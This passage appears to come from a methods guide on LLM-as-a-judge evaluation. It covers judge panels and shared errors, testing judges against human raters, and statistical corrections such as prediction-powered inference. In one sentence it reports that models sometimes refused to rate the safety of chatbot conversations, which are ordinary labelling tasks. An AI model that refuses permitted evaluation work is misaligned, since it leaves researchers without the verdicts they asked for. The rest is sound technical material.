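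The best single judge is a demanding baseline, though, because researchers identify it after seeing the results, while a developer has to choose beforehand. On SNLI the best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 84.2%. A developer who relied on that result and used Claude alone on MNLI would have got 68.3%, almost four points below the panel. Choosing GPT-4o for its reputation would have given 64.6%. In the 2024 study, too, GPT-4 was the judge most developers would have picked, but it was the weakest of the four language models on Natural Questions.

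A panel thus mainly protects the evaluator against choosing a bad judge. It is most useful when the evaluator has no human labels for the task and the candidate judges are of roughly similar quality. If there are enough labels to show that one judge is clearly better, using that judge alone is cheaper and often more accurate. In either case there is little reason to pay for nine judges, since five provide 90% of the effective votes in Kohli's data. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone even raised the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised it by 1.3 points.

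### What disagreement reveals, and what unanimity doesn't

A panel also shows where judges disagree. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, while the majority was right on 63.1% of the other 681. The judges also tended to disagree on the items that people disagreed on (correlation 0.30). Disagreement is thus a useful sign that a pair is close, ambiguous or hard, and an evaluator can send such pairs to human raters.

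Checking all 681 disputed items would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors (90%), but it would have meant checking two thirds of the data. The other 29 errors were on items where every judge gave the same wrong verdict.

Those 29 are more worrying because nothing in the votes reveals them. They make up 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. Correlation between judges makes their agreement weaker evidence, as the three-judge case shows. When three independent judges with 70% accuracy agree on one of two answers, they are right with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 93%. In the example where the judges share a single verdict on 39.1% of pairs, a unanimous verdict is right only 78% of the time, because many of the unanimous verdicts are one opinion counted three times.

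*JuryProbe* (2026) deals with judges that check factual claims without a source, where shared errors matter a great deal. If a false statement sounds plausible to one model, it often sounds plausible to the others. The method estimates how often the judges on a panel accept the same falsehoods, and checks the panel's riskier approvals against evidence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, even a different type of judge offered little protection against shared errors. The median of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of the 84 items where a cheaper model built for making decisions was confidently wrong.

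When one judge disagrees with the rest, it may be malfunctioning, it may favor a different quality, such as brevity, or it may be the only one to have detected an error. Majority voting and reliability weighting discount the dissenting judge in all three cases. Reading a few dozen of its verdicts will often show which case applies, and costs far less than adding another judge.

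## How to test a judge against human raters

More runs and more judges make a verdict steadier, but they don't show whether people would agree with it. To find out, an evaluator has to collect human labels on some of the same pairs and compare them with the judge's verdicts. A few hundred pairs are often enough if they come from the right comparison and the evaluator measures the judge against a suitable human baseline.

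A judge's consistency can't replace a comparison with human raters. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score each of 300 GPT-2 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so on 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and Llama's were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain this, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. That is unusually high for open-ended answers, perhaps because many of GPT-2's were plainly bad.

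### Designing the study

A basic validation study for pairwise comparison has five steps:

1. Draw pairs at random from the comparison that the judge is meant to decide, because a judge's accuracy depends on how similar the models are.
2. Hide the models' names, including any mention of them in the answers, and randomise the order of the answers for each rater.
3. Have at least three people judge each pair without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's.
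4. Measure how often the raters agree with each other.
5. Run the judge on the same pairs, with the prompt and order swap that it will use later, and compare its verdicts with theirs.

*Creativity Benchmark* is a good example of how to collect human ratings. Its 678 raters were advertising and marketing professionals recruited through seven industry organisations. They cast 11,012 votes on pairs of anonymous answers shown in random order, and the researchers balanced the brands and types of task across raters. Raters could pick either answer, say the two were too similar, or skip the pair by choosing "not sure", which kept their ignorance from counting as a tie. One weakness is that raters saw the models' names after voting, so they could gradually learn to recognise a model's style.

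The evaluator should also choose the judge's prompt using different pairs from those in the final test. If an evaluator tries five prompts on the same 200 pairs and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck.

### How many pairs

If the judge agrees with the human label on a share a of n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

For 80% agreement, this gives ±5.5 points on 200 pairs and ±2.5 points on 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

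Collecting more votes on the same pairs helps less than collecting more pairs. Five raters on each of 200 pairs make 1,000 comparisons with the judge, but the judge gives only one verdict per pair, so the five results for a pair tend to match. The margin of error on the judge's agreement rate is therefore between ±2.5 and ±5.5 points. If the evaluator can collect 1,000 human verdicts, a sensible compromise is to have one person judge most pairs and several people judge a random subset of 100 or so. The single verdicts make the estimate of the judge's agreement with people more precise, and the subset shows how often people agree with each other.

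Comparing two judges can also take many pairs. Suppose one judge agrees with the labels on 80% of pairs and another on 77%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of pairs. With 200 pairs, the three-point difference has a margin of error of ±5.4 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is ±2.4 points, so the same difference is unlikely to be chance.

### Which human figure to compare with

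On MT-Bench, GPT-4 could beat the human–human figure just by siding with the majority. A simple calculation shows how large this advantage can be. Take raters who each pick the more popular answer 75% of the time, independently and without ties. Such a rater agrees with

- another single rater on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs,
- the majority of three other raters on 67.2%,
- the majority of a very large group on 75%.

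A judge exactly as good as these raters would therefore appear to beat them by up to 12.5 points if the evaluator compared the judge with the raters' majority vote but individual raters with each other.

An evaluator can make the comparison fair by measuring agreement the same way for the judge and the human raters. One option is to compare the judge with individual raters, and those raters with each other. The other is to leave out one rater, then compare both the judge and that rater with the majority of the remaining raters. Agreement with the majority is more useful if the judge is meant to predict what most people prefer.

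### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the left-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test checks whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each pair that this rater judged, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the left-out rater.
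3. Let ρ_f be the share of pairs on which the judge's figure is at least as high as the rater's, and ρ_h the share on which the rater's is at least as high as the judge's.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is a margin in the judge's favour. If it is, the judge beats this rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
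6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose three people judge a pair and vote A, A and tie, and the judge votes A. If we leave out the third rater, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so only the judge gets credit. If we leave out the first rater instead, the judge and that rater each match one of the two others, so both get credit, which is why ρ_f and ρ_h can add up to more than 1.

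Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. If only one expert is available, the evaluator can recruit non-experts and test whether the judge matches the expert better than the non-experts do.

The result depends heavily on ε, the allowance made for the judge being cheaper and faster than human raters. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With expert raters, a judge with ρ_f = 0.70 can pass against raters with ρ_h = 0.85, given enough pairs. A judge that passes may therefore be worse than a human rater, but acceptable given the money and time it saves. In the study's experiments, nearly all judges passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. An evaluator should choose ε before seeing the results and explain the choice.

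On nine of the study's ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, the pairwise dataset, where GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the pairs but beat none of the three experts. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because it may have failed only for lack of data. Each expert had judged only about 82 pairs, and most pairs had just two human verdicts, so leaving out one rater left a single person to represent the group.

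A poor judge can also pass if human raters give most items the same score and the judge does too. In one dataset, human raters gave summaries the top score for consistency with their sources 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B gave similarly lopsided scores and passed, though its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare verdicts more weight in such cases. The same problem arises in pairwise comparison when one model wins nearly every pair.

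### When each rater judges only a few pairs

The alternative annotator test needs raters who have each judged dozens of the same items, but crowdworkers often do only a handful. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't require records of who gave which verdict. It draws a random sample of the items, picks three human verdicts for each, and replaces one with the judge's. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement, and repeats the procedure hundreds of times. The judge passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, that the replacement increases disagreement by 10% or more. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.50, the mixed group's must be above 0.45.

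In simulations where the correct labels were known, this test accepted better judges more often than the 2025 test did at the same rate of false acceptances. About 100 items were often enough. On a real dataset of labelled photographs, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the human raters, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

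Omar and colleagues then tried 18 judges on 20 datasets. With one standard prompting method, the judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). When each judge could use whichever of up to five methods worked, they passed in 95 (47%), although some of the increase comes from having more chances to pass. The dataset had the most effect on whether a judge passed. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasiveness.

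Passing the test means little when the human raters barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, such as images and speech, were below 0.2. Human comparisons of chatbots may be too, in which case the evaluator should write clearer instructions or find better-suited raters before testing any judge.

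### An example with persuasive arguments

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was better. To check the judge, they had 288 people each compare ten pairs from a pool of 50. The judge matched the human majority on 72% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

The 16-point gap may overstate the judge's lead, because the judge is compared with the majority while people are compared with each other. If a share q of people prefer the more popular argument, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.56 when q is about 0.67. If q varies from pair to pair, its average is lower. A single person would therefore match the majority on at most about 67% of pairs, so the judge's lead could be as small as five points. With 50 pairs, the judge's 72%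 has a margin of ±12 points. The judge is clearly better than guessing, but we can't tell from this study whether it is better or worse than a typical person.

Bamberger and colleagues also report that the judge represented the group at least as well as a left-out person 84.1% of the time. This is the average of ρ_f, which counts a pair as a success whenever the judge and the left-out person gave the same verdict. Two people disagree on 44% of pairs, and the group is equally likely to side with either of them, so a random person in the judge's place would score about 78%. A coin toss would score at least 66%. The judge's 84.1% is still a good result, but it is only about six points higher than a random person's score.

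The raters' alpha was 0.118, below the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend. The study also covers only one judge and one topic. On the persuasiveness dataset in *AltRA-Test*, replacing one of three human raters with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.06, so success on plastics doesn't show that language models can judge persuasiveness in general.

### How disputed items can make a judge look superhuman

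Choosing the pairs on which two human raters disagreed is a misleading way to test a judge on hard pairs. The raters' agreement with each other on these pairs is 0% by construction. If there are no ties, a third person must agree with one of them on every pair, so the third person's agreement with the two raters averages 50%. A coin flip would also average 50%, so by this measure both the third person and the coin would look far better than either rater.

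He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, show that this effect can explain why some judges in software engineering appear superhuman. They reanalysed three studies in which people and models rated code summaries, code readability and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change). The ratings were of single items, but the same reasoning applies to pairs.

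He and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with people's ratings of how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the messages that people disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was an alpha of 0.63, while the humans' agreement with each other was only 0.40. When each person was instead compared with the median of the others, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

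This correction wasn't enough for disputed code summaries. GPT-4 Turbo led by 0.43 on whether a summary covered the right content, for both Java and Python code. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to decide which summaries counted as disputed. The person led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4 Turbo, tested the same way, led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

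The remedy is to have some raters identify the disputed pairs and others provide the labels and the human baseline. With six raters, three can do each job. When He and colleagues did this for the commit messages, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03.

Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below a left-out human rater on all nine combinations of task and criterion. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. The comparison somewhat favours the older judges, because the original researchers had picked them as the best on these same datasets and the newer models used the old prompts. Still, an evaluator can't assume without testing that a newer model will match people better.

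### Valid for one task, not for another

The most extensive evidence that validity depends on the task comes from Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They compared 11 models of that time with human labels on 20 datasets, with over 70,000 items in all. These are some of GPT-4o's results on tasks with a fixed set of verdicts. The last column is the agreement between one person and the combined human verdict, where the researchers could estimate it:

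| Task | GPT-4o's kappa with people | One person's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, LLMBar natural pairs | 0.84 | not available |
| Following instructions, LLMBar misleading pairs | 0.58 | not available |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of replies in a conversation (Topical Chat) | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

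GPT-4o was about as good as a person at checking summaries and useless for judging replies in a conversation, although people agreed reasonably well on both. How hard a task is for people therefore doesn't predict how well a judge will do on it. On safety questions, all six models in the paper's main results had negative kappas, meaning they agreed with people less often than expected by chance. The models sometimes refused to answer these questions, and the researchers replaced refusals with random verdicts. Random verdicts would pull kappa towards zero but not below it, so the models' actual verdicts must have conflicted with people's.

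No model agreed best with human raters on every quality. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closest on whether a text was acceptable or too wordy, and two Mixtral models came closest on coherence and consistency. An evaluator who has validated a judge for one quality therefore still needs to test it separately for another. Only the LLMBar rows involve pairwise comparison, and all of these models are now old. However, the newer results from Omar and colleagues vary just as much between datasets.

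In marketing, judges did poorly on pairwise comparison itself, and their rankings were only weakly related to those of professionals. This is perhaps partly because the professionals barely distinguished the models. According to *Creativity Benchmark*, the best of 16 models would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. Each model appeared in roughly 1,400 comparisons, so its overall win rate has a margin of error of about ±2.6 percentage points. This makes the order of neighbouring models in the human ranking uncertain, and even a perfect judge would not reproduce it exactly. An evaluator who finds a weak correlation should check how well a second group of people would reproduce the first group's ranking.

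### Where human labels go wrong

Human labels are only a substitute for what the evaluator wants to know, and they contain errors. Low agreement among raters is the easiest problem to detect, because it shows up in their verdicts. It may simply reflect different tastes, but it may also mean that the instructions are unclear or that the raters aren't suited to the task, and those faults need fixing.

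Calderon and colleagues note that raters also get tired and misread instructions. An evaluator can look for these problems by showing each person a few pairs twice, far apart and with the answers in the opposite order, and checking whether agreement falls towards the end of a session. Short sessions help, especially when each comparison takes an expert an hour.

Attraction to style is harder to detect because many raters share it. If people and the judge both prefer the longer or more confident answer, their agreement will be high for the wrong reason. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that shared biases can make models and people appear aligned, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the judge and the raters share. Adding more raters of the same kind won't solve this, but the evaluator can include pairs where the correct choice is known, such as a polished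 reply with a factual mistake and a plain correct one, and measure how often the raters choose correctly.

The result also depends on who the raters are. In *Creativity Benchmark*, professionals in Australia and Britain tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while those in the United States preferred OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. On a smaller set of DICES safety conversations, four judges passed Omar and colleagues' test against all the raters pooled together. Only one of the four, Google's Gemma 3 12B, also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. If a product serves several groups, the evaluator needs enough raters from each to test the judge against each group separately.

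### Test sets without the hard cases

Researchers often remove pairs on which raters disagree, because a label with a three-to-two majority seems unreliable. PandaLM cut its human-labelled test set from 2,500 pairs to about 1,000 in this way. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but they show a judge's accuracy only on pairs that people found clear. A judge that is right on 90% of 1,000 clear pairs and 60% of 1,500 disputed ones would score 90% on the reduced set and 72% on the full one. Evaluators should report both results, with the human baseline for each.

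Using a language model to clean the test set is riskier. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studied tests made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which is meant to be grammatical. About 20 people judged each of 348 English pairs, and in 19 pairs the intended sentence did not win a majority. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the bad labels, compared with 47% for a single person.

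Because about 95% of the labels were good, a program that always chose the intended sentence would have agreed with people about as often but caught no bad labels. The English figures are based on only 19 bad labels. The difference was smaller in Quebec French, where the models caught 38% to 46% of 112 bad labels and one person caught 50%. An evaluator who needs the judge to find rare problems, such as dangerous advice, should therefore report how many of them it finds as well as its overall agreement with people.

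Tang and Qu also examined how a benchmark changes when a language model cleans it. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected some pairs whose labels people supported. Those pairs were 18.9 points harder for ten other language models than the pairs Gemini accepted. Deleting everything Gemini rejected raised those models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the benchmark lost many of the cases on which language models fail and people don't. The same could happen if a developer used one judge to clean the labels for testing another.

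### When experts or checkable answers are a better reference

Ordinary users are the right raters for a judge meant to predict what users like, but they may be unable to check one meant to measure whether medical or legal advice is sound. Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model's scores were closer to non-experts' scores than to experts'. They speculate that non-experts, and perhaps models, rely more on surface features. The expert and non-expert labels also came largely from different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. Either way, a validation study with crowdworkers may make a judge that has to stand in for specialists look better than it is.

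Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to use them on fewer pairs. In Calderon and colleagues' single-expert version of the test, the expert labels a small sample, and the judge is compared with non-experts on how well each matches those labels. This comparison is fair only if the non-experts are reasonably capable. Careless ones can make almost any judge look good, so a published result should describe who the raters were and how often they agreed.

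For code, mathematics and factual questions, testing whether an answer is correct is usually better than asking raters to vote. Running a program shows whether it works, regardless of how many raters find it convincing. Many real requests, such as those for a data analysis, need an answer that is both correct and easy to read. The evaluator can then check the numbers automatically and ask people to compare the writing only when both answers are correct.

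## Combining automatic verdicts with a small number of human labels

An evaluator who has tested a judge against people already has a few hundred pairs with both a human label and a judge's verdict. The evaluator can also use these pairs to correct the win rate calculated from the judge's verdicts on thousands of unlabelled pairs, and to help decide which individual verdicts to accept and which to pass to a stronger judge or a person.

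### Inverting the error formula

The lopsided judge in the earlier example gave model A a win rate of 43% instead of 55%, because it agreed with people on 70% of the pairs where they preferred A (q₁) but on 90% of those where they preferred B (q₂). An evaluator who knows these two rates can solve the error formula for the human win rate p:

p = (w + q₂ − 1) / (q₁ + q₂ − 1)

With w = 0.43, this gives 0.33 / 0.60 = 0.55, the correct figure. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the same correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

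In practice the evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₂. Suppose the judge compares A and B on 2,000 pairs without human labels and on another 200 that people have labelled. People preferred A on 110 of the 200, and the judge agreed on 77 of those. They preferred B on the other 90, and the judge agreed on 81. The standard error of the corrected win rate is approximately

√( w(1 − w)/n + p²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·q₂(1 − q₂)/m₂ ) / (q₁ + q₂ − 1)

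Here n is 2,000, m₁ is 110 and m₂ is 90. The first term under the root comes from the limited number of unlabelled pairs, and the other two come from the uncertainty in q₁ and q₂. The 95% margin is ±9.8 points. If the evaluator knew q₁ and q₂ exactly, it would be ±3.6 points.

The denominator, q₁ + q₂ − 1, measures how much the judge's verdict depends on what people prefer. When it is zero, the judge picks A equally often whichever answer people prefer, so its verdicts contain no information about their preferences. When it is just above zero, the correction is possible but too imprecise to be useful. For example, a judge with q₁ = q₂ = 0.55 has a denominator of 0.10, which multiplies every sampling error by ten. With the same 200 labels, the margin of error would be ±72 points.

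Even with the 70/90 judge, adding 2,000 verdicts and the correction made the estimate less precise than one based on the 200 human labels alone, which give A a win rate of 55% with a margin of ±6.9 points. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out how often people preferred A in the labelled pairs.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction improves on using the human labels alone. For two evenly matched models and a judge with q₁ = q₂, the judge must agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs for the correction to help, even if it can judge an unlimited number of pairs. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes between Alpaca-13B and other models. None was accurate enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

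Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the Chatbot Arena win rates of six models from 2023, then corrected the estimates using human labels on 10% of the pairs. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

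Ties make the correction harder because the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge gives each of three verdicts for each human label, which means six independent rates instead of two. If people rarely declare a tie, the rates for comparisons they label as ties will be very uncertain.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method uses the same labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's win rate on the unlabelled pairs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

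estimate = judge's win rate on unlabelled pairs + average of (human − judge) on labelled pairs

A preference for A counts as 1 and a preference for B as 0. In the example, people preferred A on 110 of the 200 labelled pairs, and the judge picked A on 77 + 9 = 86. The average difference is (110 − 86)/200 = 0.12, so the estimate is 0.43 + 0.12 = 0.55.

For the confidence interval, the evaluator adds two variances:

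1. The judge's win rate on 2,000 pairs has a variance of 0.43 × 0.57 / 2,000 ≈ 0.00012.
2. The difference is +1 on 33 labelled pairs, −1 on 9 and 0 on the other 158. Its variance is 42/200 − 0.12² = 0.1956, and dividing by 200 gives about 0.00098.

The sum is 0.0011, its square root is 0.033, and the 95% margin is ±6.5 points.

This is slightly better than using the labels alone because it adjusts for labelled pairs that are unusual. If the judge had picked A on 46% of the unlabelled pairs and still on 43% of the labelled ones, the labelled pairs would probably be a little unfavourable to A, and the estimate would rise to 58%.

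A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less than full weight when it is unreliable. It averages the estimate above with the one from the labels alone, using the weight that minimises the variance. In the example the best weight on the judge-based estimate is 0.55:

| Method | A's win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 43% | ±2.2 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 55% | ±6.9 points |
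| Inverted error formula | 55% | ±9.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 55% | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 55% | ±5.6 points |

Using the judge alone gives the smallest margin, but it is the only method that gives a wrong answer. With the best weight, the 200 human labels are about as informative as 300 would be without the judge. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's preferences, the weight would fall to about zero and the evaluator would be relying on the labels alone, whereas the inverted formula would break down.

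Several studies from 2026 apply these corrections to current judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested them on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. It treated only 10% of the votes in each comparison as labelled, which left 41 to 49 labels for each. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that this study found PPI++ more efficient than the inverted formula, especially in simulations with poor judges.

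*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to search results, where people label individual documents but the score is for a whole query. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and can let them differ between groups of outputs.

### Reusing labels for another model

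Unlike prediction-powered inference, the inverted formula doesn't require the labelled pairs to have the same human win rate as the unlabelled ones. Suppose the labels come from an older comparison in which people preferred A's predecessor on 75% of pairs, and the judge's q₁ and q₂ were 0.70 and 0.90 there too. The judge would have given the predecessor 55%, which is 20 points too low. Prediction-powered inference would add those 20 points to the new 43% and get 63%, eight points too high, while the inverted formula would still give 55%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the inverted formula was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the labelled data had a different proportion of correct answers.

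Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model saves far more human labels than either method does otherwise, but this works only if q₁ and q₂ are the same for each model. Judges that favour long answers or models from their own family violate that condition.

Fiedler shows how badly this can go wrong. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and two judges marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points:

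| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Inverted formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Inverted formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

When the correction used shared error rates, it made the wrong estimate worse, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. When it used separate rates, the intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ picked the right model but overstated its lead.

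In this case, the human labels clearly showed that the judges were less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. For Gemma's answers, q₁ + q₂ − 1 was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two models' figures was small enough to be due to chance, but the formula with shared error rates still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead of 6 to 9 points when the models were practically tied. PPI++ estimated a difference of less than one point.

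Fiedler recommends that evaluators report whether and how they corrected the win rate, how many labels they used, whether the labelled answers came from the models being compared, and the judge's error rates for each model with confidence intervals. When the error rates are high or differ between models, evaluators should weaken their claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result. Fiedler's experiments concern single answers, but the same advice applies to pairwise win rates because the judge's error rates can differ between pairs of models.

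### Why a judge rarely replaces more than half the labels

Could a better correction make 200 labels do the work of 2,000? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Even with unlimited free verdicts, each label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the running example ρ is 0.60, so the limit is 1.57, and 200 labels can never be worth more than about 314.

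For two evenly matched models and a judge that is equally accurate in both directions, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus 1. This gives the following limits:

| Judge's agreement with people | Most that one label can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.19 labels |
| 80% | 1.56 |
| 85% | 1.96 |
| 90% | 2.78 |
| 95% | 5.26 |

A judge must therefore agree with people on more than 85% of such pairs to cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Human experts agreed with each other less often than that on MT-Bench.

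The paper's best-known result concerns strong models. If the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, then ρ² is at most one half, so no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

A judge can agree with the truth on most answers and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that marks 90% of its answers as correct at random, without reading them, agrees with the truth on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Its average verdict also matches the model's accuracy, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong. To be useful, a judge has to recognise the model's rare mistakes, and a judge that is weaker than the model will often make the same mistakes or reject answers that are better than its own.

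The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each human label and each verdict has two possible values, so there are no ties.
- The evaluator labels a random sample of the pairs in question.
- The correction must be unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, and it learns them only from these labels.
- The judge's agreement rate is no higher than the model's score.

In pairwise comparison, a model's score is its win rate, so the last assumption often fails when the two models are close. For example, the 70/90 judge agrees with people on 79% of pairs, while A's win rate is 55%. The factor-of-two result then doesn't apply, but the general limit still does, and in this example it is stricter than a factor of two.

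The assumption is more likely to hold when a strong new model beats an older baseline on most prompts. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) gives an example with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which people preferred to its opponents in 76% of 5,360 comparisons. GPT-5.2, used as the judge, matched 68.3% of the human votes across the data. If its agreement was about the same on GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons, always picking GPT-4 Turbo would have matched more votes than GPT-5.2, and the factor-of-two limit would apply.

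In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench nearly doubled the value of the labels for some models but did not fully double it for any. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the value more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, this raised the gain to slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, but the gain stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

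A judge can be more accurate than the model it evaluates when answers are much easier to check than to produce, as with solutions to a puzzle. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. Reusing old error rates also avoids the limit, because the evaluator then assumes that those rates still hold, which the proof does not. Fiedler's biology example shows the risk of that assumption.

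Halving the number of human labels may still be worth a lot to a team evaluating its strongest model on expert work. If each comparison takes an expert an hour, cutting 400 labels to 200 saves 200 hours, but the remaining labels still take weeks of expert work.

A judge can't fully replace human votes over time either. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies a ranking system that chooses which models to show people next. With a judge, the system needs fewer human votes to reach the same precision. But if the chance of asking people about a pair of models shrinks towards zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate no longer improves at the usual rate, even with a judge.

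### Trusting only the confident verdicts

Correcting the average doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. When a developer needs the individual verdicts, for instance as training data, it is better to use the human labels to decide when to trust the judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that does this with a statistical guarantee.

The first step is to measure the judge's confidence. Asking the judge how sure it is works poorly, as does using the probability it assigns to its verdict. For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval data, both measures differed from the actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead put a few example verdicts from one human rater in the prompt and ask the judge to predict that rater's verdict on the new pair. They repeat this with examples from up to five raters and average the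 probabilities, so confidence is low when the predicted verdicts disagree. This reduced the average error to 9.5 points.

Simulated Annotators may depend less on simulating real people than its name suggests. When the researchers replaced the verdicts in the examples with random ones, the error was still only 11.3 points, so most of the improvement came from averaging over several prompts with examples. This is convenient for evaluators who have only one label per pair.

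The second step is to set a threshold. Suppose the evaluator wants the judge to agree with people on at least 85% of the pairs it decides, and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target:

1. Start with a very high confidence threshold and take the labelled pairs that exceed it.
2. Count how often the judge disagrees with people on those pairs, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate.
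3. If the limit is at most 15%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. Stop when the limit exceeds 15%, and keep the last threshold that passed.

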